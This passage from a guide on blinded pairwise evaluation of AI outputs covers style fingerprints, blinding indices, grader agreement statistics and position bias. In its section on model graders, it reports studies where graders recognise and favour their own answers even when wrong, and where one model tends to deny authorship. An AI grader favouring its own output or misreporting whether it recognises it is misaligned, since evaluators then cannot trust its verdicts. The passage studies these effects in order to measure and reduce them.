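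Subtracting a constant from each label's scores wouldn't fix this. Sonnet scored AI labels above human names on Popov's four documents, but did the opposite on 90 texts written by models. There, only about 18% of the variation that labels caused in Sonnet's marks was consistent across texts, compared with about 63% for each of the other two models. Popov also had to put the filename in the prompt, and a small follow-up with uploaded files gave a different effect. Popov therefore suggests scrambling the metadata before grading, and warns that traces in the writing itself are harder to remove.

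### How style gives the source away

Each model has habits of wording and layout that a program can learn. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier identified which of five chat models had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, and shuffling the words barely reduced it. Much of the signal must therefore lie in word choice.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how much of this signal survives editing. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, so that guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Their main classifier did far better on every version of the text:

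| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| Without opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased by a model | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased and then stripped in the same way | 55.9% |

Removing em dashes and headings only partly hides which model wrote an output. When Modarres and colleagues stripped out features such as length, layout and punctuation, the accuracy of a classifier that used only those features fell from 52% to 26%, but one that used wording still reached 68%. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was between 61% and 72% for pairs of Llama models, where guessing gives 50%, so the source is easier to hide when an evaluator compares two versions of the same model.

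Writing habits also carry over from one version of a model to the next. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a classifier identified the model family behind a text 74% of the time, even when both the model version and the kind of writing were new to it. A grader who knows last year's models may likewise find it easier to recognize this year's.

These classifiers learn from thousands of labelled texts, which graders don't usually have. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) shows that far fewer examples can help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read analyses of political statements and identified which of four models wrote them. It was right 70% of the time with no examples and 99.6% of the time after seeing 40 labelled ones. Llama 3.3 70B was right only 39% of the time with the same examples. The texts were easy to tell apart because they all followed a fixed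 format and GPT-5.2 kept repeating the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

People are usually poor at the related task of telling human writing from AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, finds that on average they do no better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes six experiments with 4,600 participants, whose accuracy was 50–52%. It also describes an earlier study of GPT-3 in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

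Some people identify AI-written text better than these averages suggest. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that frequent users identify AI-written articles accurately, while people who rarely use such tools identify them badly and are overconfident. Professionals who agree to grade AI outputs are likely to use AI often, so an average for the general public is weak evidence of whether a panel of these graders is blind.

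Public arenas that reveal the models' names after each vote give regular users a growing set of labelled examples. A user who learns to recognise a model from these could vote for it regardless of the quality of its answer, even with its name hidden.

### Rewriting outputs to a common style

An evaluator could have a model rewrite every output in the same style before grading. Chae and colleagues did this with their research proposals, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the graders. It made sense there because the graders were supposed to judge the ideas. For the cost memo, the graders are also judging clarity, so a rewriter that clarifies a confusing paragraph makes that memo look better than it was. The rewriter may also drop a caveat or introduce an error.

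Tests can catch some of this damage in code. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, restyled programs and confirmed that the new versions gave the same results on every test case. Essays have no such test. Rewriting also only partly hides the source, since the classifier of Modarres and colleagues still identified the right model for more than half of the paraphrased and stripped answers. And if the rewriter belongs to the same family as a contestant, it may make every output sound like that contestant.

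For most purposes, it seems better to remove names and metadata, show both outputs in the same format, and otherwise leave them intact. The evaluator can then have a second group of graders judge a sample of rewritten pairs. If the result barely changes, neither clues to the source nor differences in style affected it much. If it does change, the evaluator can't tell which was responsible, because rewriting removes both.

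### Measuring whether graders could tell

The simplest test is to ask graders which output came from which source, with "don't know" as an allowed answer. Clinical researchers summarise the replies with *Bang's index*, named after the statistician Heejung Bang:

$$\text{Bang's index} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{don't know}}$$

With 60 correct guesses, 20 wrong ones and 20 "don't know" answers, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40. An index of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly. If the 20 undecided graders had guessed at random, about ten would have been right and ten wrong, and the index would still be about 0.40. If the 100 answers are independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.56.

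Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give 0.2 as a strict limit for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but they call these cutoffs ad hoc and prefer to see the estimate with its interval. The index can be low even when the source has leaked to some graders. If 15 graders guess correctly, none guess wrongly and 85 say they don't know, the index is only 0.15, even though everyone who guessed was right. An evaluator should therefore report all three counts.

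Medical studies comparing AI with people show what good blinding looks like. In a trial by He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists guessed whether each initial reading of a heart scan came from AI or from a sonographer, the technician who takes such scans. For the AI readings, 557 guesses were right, 427 were wrong and 756 were "don't know". This gives a blinding index, the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, of 0.07. For the sonographers' readings it was 0.09. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists tried to tell AI from junior colleagues. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest, an overall index of about 0.02. But a diagnostic reading is short and follows a standard form, so these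 results don't show that a long memo would be as easy to disguise.

When graders judge one output at a time, the evaluator should calculate the index separately for each source. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, but so did 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture. The index was 1 in the real group and −0.81 in the sham group. Most patients in both groups gave the same answer, so their guesses contained little information about which treatment they had received. Pooling the 63 patients would give 44 correct guesses and 19 wrong ones, an index of 0.40, because the real group was twice as large.

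In a pairwise evaluation, graders can instead say which of the two outputs came from a named source. Randomizing which side each output appears on then protects against the same problem, since a grader who always guesses "left" will be right about half the time. But the question has to offer only two sources, because with four, random guesses would be 25% right and 75% wrong, and perfect blinding would give an index of −0.50.

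Graders who guess the source before judging may start to look for clues, and the radiologists in the ultrasound study did guess first. Asking for a guess after every verdict has a similar effect on the next pair. The evaluator can avoid this by asking only at the end, or by asking a separate group of similar graders. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most clinical trials never measure whether blinding worked.

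### When a correct guess is not a leak

Graders can identify a source without recognising anything about its style. Suppose they know that model X has a good reputation and guess that it wrote whichever output is better. If X's output really is better in 70 of 100 pairs, they will make 70 correct guesses and 30 wrong ones, and Bang's index will be 0.40. Graders who recognise X's style 70% of the time would produce the same number. The two cases look different only when the evaluator separates the pairs that X won from those it lost:

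| How graders guess | X's output is better (70 pairs) | X's output is worse (30 pairs) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| They assume that X wrote the better one | 70 right, 0 wrong | 0 right, 30 wrong | 0.40 |
| They recognise X's style 70% of the time | 49 right, 21 wrong | 21 right, 9 wrong | 0.40 |

The evidence about which output is better has to come from something other than these graders' verdicts, such as an automatic check. Using those verdicts, the evaluator couldn't distinguish a grader who preferred an output because they recognised it as X's from one who preferred it and then guessed it was X's.

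Models do guess in this way. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models which of the ten had written each of a set of texts of about 500 words. They guessed correctly about 10% of the time, no better than chance. But they named GPT or Claude models in 97.7% of their guesses, though those models had written only 40% of the texts, and the reasons they gave often associated good writing with those names. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older experiment in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they thought best.

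The evaluator can also test recognition on pairs of equal quality, by asking graders to guess the source of outputs that pass the same checks and that other graders rated about equally. Graders who still do better than chance are probably using style. Chae and colleagues matched their outputs this way, pairing only selections that the same grader had rated within 0.25 points of each other.

Neither design shows whether the guesses affect the verdicts. Testing that requires randomly assigned labels, as in the Queneau experiment. Together, the two kinds of evidence give a rough estimate of how much the guesses change the verdicts. In the Queneau experiment, true labels lowered GPT-4's share among human graders by 7.5 points, and false labels raised it by 6.2. If 60% of graders guess correctly and 20% wrongly, and a guess has the same effect as a printed label, the net loss is 0.6 × 7.5 − 0.2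 × 6.2, or about 3 points. For the model graders, on which labels had larger effects, the loss would be about 9 points. Graders are presumably less sure of a guess than of a label, so the real losses are probably smaller, but 3 points is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on Arena.

### Model graders that recognise their own text

If a model grader can recognize its own output, removing names doesn't blind it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. The model put the probability that it had written them at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. It was about as confident that it had written summaries by the base model it was trained from. Using a grader from the same family as a contestant may therefore cause much the same problem as using the contestant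 itself.

One possible explanation is that a model can predict its own text more easily. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next word or word fragment as they read, and every one was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. But predictability can't be the whole explanation, because Llama could predict famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very easily and still correctly answered that it hadn't written them.

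Bai and colleagues found much less recognition. They asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and most did worse than they would have by always answering no. But these answers may understate how well a model can recognize its own text, because they also depend on how readily it claims authorship. GPT-5 almost always answered no, and once gave the reason that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". A low Bang's index is therefore weaker evidence of blinding for a model grader than for a person with no reason to deny recognizing the source.

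Mahbub and Feng tested whether recognizing its own answer affects a grader's verdict. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When a grader's own answer was wrong, the grader was much more likely to prefer it if it had identified that answer as its own in a separate conversation (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing two words of the grader's answer with synonyms reduced recognition and made the verdicts more accurate. The same replacements had much less effect when graders judged other models' answers, so they were probably not just making the answers worse.

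Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough disguise, in which each grader paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the grader's own style. The graders then recognized their own answers more often and showed a stronger preference for them when they were wrong. With no difference in style left, the graders apparently picked the answer they agreed with, which would usually be their own. Rewriting can't hide that agreement, because the grader still uses its own view of which answer is correct.

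The practical remedy is to choose graders from model families that have no output in the comparison. When that is impossible, the evaluator can report results with and without each model's verdicts on its own family. Testing whether a grader recognizes an output's source is easier with models than with people, because the evaluator can ask the model to guess in a new conversation, where the question can't influence any verdict.

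## Measuring how far graders agree

Two graders who don't know where the outputs came from can still disagree about which one is better. Asking more graders can reduce disagreement caused by error, but it won't remove disagreement caused by real differences in what people want.

### How GDPval's experts judged

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, gives unusually detailed evidence about agreement between experts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. One task, for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, is to make an illustrated PDF that explains how to handle reservations.

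For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, an expert in the task's occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. The expert ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

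To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number $H$. It is 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a win or a loss scores 0.5. The experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8%. OpenAI also built a grader based on GPT-5 as a cheaper substitute, and its agreement with the experts was 65.7%. Both figures leave out 12 tasks that the model grader couldn't handle reliably, for example because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

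Patwardhan and colleagues also took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". Many of the original losses must have been narrow, and a second expert is presumably most likely to disagree with the first on those.

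### Correcting for luck

Whether 70.8% is a good result depends on how often the experts would have agreed by luck. Two graders who toss coins agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes this part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two graders give the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each grader gave each verdict at their overall rate but ignored the outputs. Suppose one grader prefers system A in 60% of pairs and the other in 50%. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. A kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative kappa means they agree less often than that.

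Plain kappa treats a tie against a win as seriously as a loss against a win. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_i\, q_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of pairs on which the first grader gives verdict $i$ and the second gives verdict $j$, $p_i$ is the first grader's overall rate of verdict $i$, and $q_j$ is the second grader's overall rate of verdict $j$. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how serious the disagreement is. When one grader calls a tie and the other a win, the disagreement counts half as much as a loss against a win under *linear* weights, and a quarter as much under *quadratic* weights.

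The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, recalculated the agreement between two raters who had classified 80 patients as having a good recovery, a moderate disability or a severe one. Plain kappa was 0.69, linear kappa 0.74 and quadratic kappa 0.79. Researchers often use fixed ranges of kappa to label agreement "fair" or "substantial", but Warrens warns that the same ranges can't be used for every version.

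*Krippendorff's alpha* follows the same idea but allows any number of graders:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same pair, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole set. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Of their 20 answers, 14 are "0" and 6 are "1", so two answers drawn at random would differ 44% of the time, which makes $D_e$ 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or about 0.10, so their 60% agreement was barely better than chance.

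Alpha also depends on a rule for how far apart two answers are. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5 and leave some blank. Alpha is 0.74 if any two different ratings count as equally far apart, and 0.85 if the distance grows with the square of the difference between them. An alpha reported without its rule is hard to compare with others.

Patwardhan and colleagues didn't correct for chance. They considered kappa and alpha "less directly applicable here" because their scores are ordinal, running from loss through tie to win. This is a fair objection to plain kappa, which ignores the order. But Cohen designed weighted kappa for disagreements of different sizes, and Krippendorff lists ordinal scores, more than two observers and missing answers among the things alpha can handle. GDPval's formula already gives half credit when one grader chooses a tie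 and the other a win or loss, as linear weights do, so it lacks only the correction for chance.

That correction depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose that 45% of verdicts are losses for the model, 15% ties and 40% wins. These rates are an assumption for illustration, not GDPval's own figures. Two verdicts drawn at random would then be opposite with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.36, and exactly one of them would be a tie with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. Chance agreement is 1 − 0.36 − 0.5 × 0.255, or about 51%, and the corrected agreement is

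$$\frac{0.708 - 0.5125}{1 - 0.5125} \approx 0.40$$

Different verdict rates couldn't make this figure much higher. If all graders share the same rates, two random verdicts differ by at most 0.5 on average, which happens when half are wins and half are losses. The experts' verdicts differed by 0.292 on average, so their corrected agreement is at most 1 − 0.292/0.5, or about 0.42.

Correcting for chance also widens the gap between the model grader and the experts. At the assumed rates, the grader's corrected agreement with experts is about 0.30, roughly a quarter below the 0.40 between experts. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts.

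### When one system nearly always wins

Kappa falls when verdicts are lopsided, even if raw agreement stays the same. In each row below, two graders judge 100 pairs of outputs from systems A and B and agree on 80. Each grader prefers A in ten of the other 20 pairs.

| Both prefer A | Both prefer B | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 75 | 5 | 80% | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 |

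In the last row each grader prefers A 90% of the time, so luck alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, slightly more than they reached. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, where the graders only ever agree on one of the two verdicts and kappa is negative. Some critics blame the way kappa estimates agreement by luck. Warrens cites the argument that there is no good reason to think graders who guess would choose each verdict as often as they do when judging properly. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports a similar objection from the statistician Gwet.

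This objection is particularly strong in a blinded pairwise evaluation. A program puts the outputs on random sides, so a grader who ignores their content cannot favour A. If both graders see the outputs on the same sides, the evaluator can instead record each verdict as "left" or "right". Each side then wins about half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is about 0.60 in all three rows.

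Kappa calculated with the labels A and B measures whether graders agree about which tasks are exceptions to the usual result, while kappa calculated with left and right measures whether they agree about which output is better at all. A company that wants one system for everything needn't worry about the −0.11, because both graders clearly prefer A. The figure is a serious concern if the company hopes to send some tasks to B, because the graders never agreed on a single task that B did better.

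Lopsided verdicts also help explain why agreement in GDPval was highest for the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this partly to experts seldom preferring those models' work. GPT-4o beat the human professional only 12.5% of the time. If we again assume that another 5% of its comparisons were ties, two random verdicts on its work would agree about 75% of the time by GDPval's formula, which is more than the experts' overall average of 70.8%. High agreement about a weak model is therefore poor evidence that experts would agree about two strong ones.

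In Patwardhan and colleagues' updated 2026 results, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with professionals. As models win more of these comparisons, raw agreement could rise again without any improvement in the grading.

### How to count ties

Many disagreements are about whether a difference is big enough to matter, not about which output is better. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) studied whether safety training makes a model's answers less helpful in some languages than in others. GPT-5-mini compared answers from models with and without their safety training. To check its grading, three native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each judged about 100 of the same pairs in their own language. Kappa between GPT-5-mini and each person was between 0.63 and 0.66.

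Of the 292 verdicts, 67 differed. In 47 of these, one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. In the remaining 20, they picked opposite winners. These counts give very different levels of agreement, depending on what the evaluator does with ties:

| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third verdict | 77% | 0.65 |
| A tie earns half credit, as in GDPval | 85% | 0.68 |
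| Leave out every pair with a tie | 90% | 0.80 |

The last column assumes that the two kinds of model won equally often. The highest figure is the least complete because it leaves out the 94 pairs that at least one grader called a tie. In exactly half of those pairs, the other grader picked a winner. Graders agreed much less on whether a pair was a tie (kappa of about 0.56) than on which output won (0.80).

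Graders disagree partly because they have different thresholds for calling a tie. Yoon and colleagues told the human graders to call a tie when two answers were indistinguishable in quality, while the model grader used a five-point scale. An evaluator can bring the thresholds closer together by giving every grader a few worked examples and the same definition of a tie, such as "you would not mind which of these you received". Banning ties would raise raw agreement on some pairs, but only because graders would have to guess, and two guesses agree half the time.

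Half credit rewards hedging. At the rates assumed for GDPval, a grader who called every pair a tie would score 57.5% against the experts, while one who guessed at random, choosing each verdict as often as the experts do, would score 51%. Under weighted kappa, the first grader would score 0, so it is worth reporting kappa next to the raw figure.

### Asking the same grader twice

A grader whose verdicts change at random can't agree reliably with anyone else, so it makes sense to measure a grader's agreement with itself first. This is also inexpensive when the grader is a model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small and now old OpenAI models, judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The test was hard because the pairs were deliberately close in quality.

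On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The rate was 2.9% on 14 pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. Most of the factual questions were in the more consistent group, and most of the coding, writing and reasoning tasks were in the other. The least consistent pair was a reasoning task, where the most common verdict got only 44% of the votes.

Two runs disagree with each other more often than these rates suggest, because either one can depart from the model's usual verdict. If a model does so 20% of the time, two runs will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The order of the answers also changed between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips.

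A model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of unusual verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated votes at the normal setting also helped, though with diminishing returns. One run matched the model's 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and eleven runs 95%. On the 15 unstable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

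However, collecting more votes from the same model only gives a better estimate of the verdict that model gives most often. After 50 votes each, the two models' majority verdicts still differed on 7 of the 29 pairs (kappa 0.51). If every pair has one right verdict, at least 7 of those 58 majority verdicts (12%) must be wrong, and further votes would not correct them. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

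An evaluator who needs a reliable verdict on one pair and can do eleven runs should spread them over different models and prompt wordings.

A grader can also be almost perfectly consistent and still agree poorly with human graders. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human graders, and were too high by an average of 23 and 10 points.

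Disagreement among the people can't explain this, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.97. Graders usually agree far less on open-ended work. Agreement was perhaps higher here because GPT-2, a very weak model, wrote the answers and many faults were obvious. Stronger graders would presumably do better, and the study used single scores rather than pairwise verdicts. But it shows that a repeat test can't replace a comparison with people.

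### Does comparing side by side help?

The case for pairwise judging rests partly on the belief that people agree more when they compare than when they rate. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested this with professional translators. Three translators judged each passage in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply said which of two was better. Song and colleagues converted all the results into a win, loss or tie for each pair and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

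| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Only say which is better | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing a winner without marking errors produced hardly more agreement than judging the translations separately. Agreement rose clearly only when translators also marked errors, and then mainly for German. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors made the decision clearer, while translators who only chose a winner had to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. Agreement in both side-by-side methods was highest for the shortest passages, which is consistent with the concern that comparing long outputs overloads memory.

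However, simple comparison took about 60% less time than marking errors one translation at a time, while marking errors side by side took about 20% more. An evaluator could therefore collect about three simple comparisons in the time it takes to do one side-by-side marking. That may make simple comparison the better choice for ranking systems, but side-by-side marking also records why one translation won.

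These alphas are low partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. They still found stable rankings with every method, since an average over hundreds of passages can be reliable even when individual verdicts are not.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Independent errors largely cancel in a panel, as they did for the hurried graders of the cost memos. If each of $n$ graders is right with probability $p$, and $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

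$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each grader is independently correct with probability $p = 0.69$, the majority verdict is correct 77% of the time with three graders, 89% with nine, and about 95% with seventeen.

Raw agreement alone doesn't determine $p$. If there were no ties and errors were independent, the 71% agreement in GDPval would mean each grader is right about 82% of the time. But graders who make the same mistakes can agree 71% of the time with much lower accuracy.

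Shared mistakes also limit how much a larger panel improves accuracy. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs, the worse output is so polished that each grader has only a 10% chance of choosing correctly. On the other pairs, each grader is right about 84% of the time, so overall accuracy is still 69%.

| | All errors independent | A shared weakness on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One grader is right | 69% | 69% |
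| Two graders agree | 57% | 75% |
| A majority of 17 is right | 95% | 80% |

The graders in the right-hand column agree with each other more often but form a less accurate panel. A panel of seventeen gets almost every ordinary pair right and almost every polished pair wrong, and a panel of a thousand would still score 80%. An evaluator who saw only the agreement figures would choose this panel.

Seventeen runs of one model resemble the right-hand column, because they all share that model's blind spots. Seventeen people recruited from one firm may share some blind spots too. Mixing graders from different backgrounds, or models from different developers, makes their errors more likely to differ but doesn't guarantee it.

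### Reliability of the scores

Researchers who mark essays by comparative judgement often can't calculate kappa, because few judges see the same pair. They usually report *separation reliability* instead, which describes the fitted scores and not the individual verdicts:

$$R = \frac{V - E}{V}$$

$V$ is the variance of the essays' scores, and $E$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The observed variance includes both real differences and error, so $R$ estimates the share that is real. If the scores have a variance of 2.25 and a typical standard error of 0.6, then $E$ is 0.36 and $R$ is $(2.25 - 0.36)/2.25 = 0.84$.

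A high value may reflect a wide spread in essay quality more than precise judging. Suppose the same judges, still with a standard error of 0.6, mark a class of students of similar ability, whose scores have a variance of only 0.64. $R$ falls to 0.44, although the judging is just as precise. Similarly, adding a few very weak models to a leaderboard would raise its separation reliability without helping anyone tell the best models apart.

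The way pairs are chosen can also inflate $R$. Some schemes save effort by matching essays whose provisional scores are close. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared with other early winners. It only has to win half of those comparisons to keep its high score, so the scores spread out more than the essays' real quality does. It is safer to divide the judges into two groups at random, fit the scores separately for each group, and correlate the two sets.

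Even this check measures only reliability. If all the judges reward length, both groups will rank the long essays highest, so the two sets of scores will match closely and $R$ will be high.

### When graders want different things

Two graders can disagree without either being wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed that at least one must be. For example, they may prefer different legal memos because one wants a two-page summary and the other wants every precedent listed. This could also happen in GDPval, where Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Two experts who valued these qualities differently could consistently rank the same deliverables in opposite orders.

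Having graders judge some pairs again after a few weeks helps to separate lasting differences between them from slips. If graders repeat their own verdicts 95% of the time but agree with one another on only 70% of pairs, slips can explain about 5 of the 30 points of disagreement. The rest comes from lasting differences. GDPval's 70.8% agreement rate can't show how much of the disagreement comes from slips.

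A stable difference between graders may come from one grader overlooking the same kind of fault every time, rather than from a difference in taste. In the cost memo example, a grader who never opens the spreadsheets will consistently prefer the smooth memo with the wrong total. When graders disagree, the evaluator can show them each other's written reasons and ask them to judge again. If the grader who skipped the spreadsheets switches after learning about the missing row, the disagreement was about a fact. If both know about every fault and still differ on whether clarity outweighs a small omission, they probably want different things. The results from the German translations suggest that overlooked faults often contribute to disagreement, since agreement rose when translators had to mark errors in both versions before their verdicts were compared.

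Majority voting hides differences in taste. If 60% of a product's users prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, the majority of a large panel will almost always choose the short answer, and the preference will look nearly unanimous. Reporting the 60–40 split is more useful, with separate figures for groups that have different needs, such as specialists and beginners. Asking graders for separate verdicts on accuracy and presentation can also show whether they disagree about these qualities or only about how much each one matters.

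Giving more weight to graders who fit the overall ranking helps when the other graders are careless. But when the others are the 40% who want more detail, this weighting treats their preferences as noise and gives them even less influence than an ordinary vote would.

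## Biases that remain when the source is hidden

A grader who can't tell where two outputs came from may still prefer one for a poor reason, such as that it is on the left, longer, or worded more confidently. A model acting as the grader may also prefer an output that it wrote. Position bias is the easiest of these to handle, because the evaluator decides which output goes where. Length and tone are part of the outputs, so they can bias every comparison involving a given system.

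### Position

A grader that has trouble telling which of two outputs is better may choose based on their order. The *swap test* measures this bias by having the grader judge each pair twice, in opposite orders. If the grader picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different output each time, so the evaluator can tell that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing which output is better. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs for which the grader picks the same output in both orders.

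Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran the test on twelve model graders, using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the graders changed 35.2% of their verdicts when the order was swapped. They chose whichever output came first in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%, and in the remaining 16% they called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Other recent studies found similar rates. Eight graders in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, changed 31.4% of their verdicts on average, and Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, found that graders of English-to-Chinese translations changed about a third.

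Some verdicts that change when the two outputs are swapped would have changed anyway. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs again in the same order. An evaluator should therefore repeat some pairs in the same order and compare how often verdicts change with and without the swap.

A grader can also be inconsistent without favouring either side overall. Qwen3-32B, one of the graders in *PRIMEAPE*, chose the first output twice in 4.9% of cases and the second twice in 5.7%, so its average lean was almost zero, but it still changed 32% of its verdicts. The best graders in that study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 13%. People's average lean can also be negligible. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that the output labelled A won 49.94%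 of 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Arena.

Studies disagree about whether model graders favour the first or second output. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had three models judge nearly 28,000 pairs in random order, and all three favoured the second output. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position regardless of order on 795 pairs of summaries, and on 794 of them it chose the second. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first output in *PRIMEAPE* but the second in *BayesJudge*.

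Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found a likely reason. Four graders compared pairs of news summaries, with the article placed either before or after both summaries in the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 kept choosing whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. A published estimate of a model's position bias may therefore have the wrong sign for a different prompt, so evaluators need to run the swap test on their own prompts.

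### What averaging two orders does

Suppose system A's output is clearly better in 36 of 100 pairs and system B's in 24, and the grader picks the left-hand output in the other 40. A scores 76% if it is always on the left and 36% if it is always on the right. Averaging the two orders gives 56%, the same as calling all 40 close pairs ties. This removes the advantage of being on the left, but it can't recover which output was better in the close pairs. If A's was in fact slightly better in 30 of them, A should have scored 66% rather than 56%.

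Putting A on a random side and judging each pair once also gives 56% on average, with half as many judgments as judging every pair in both orders. When two systems are close and new tasks are easy to find, judging twice as many tasks once each gives a more precise win rate with this grader, unless its verdict depends on position in more than half of the pairs. When judging once is more precise, it makes sense to swap only a sample of pairs to measure the bias and use the remaining judgments on new tasks. If tasks are scarce, swapping every pair is better.

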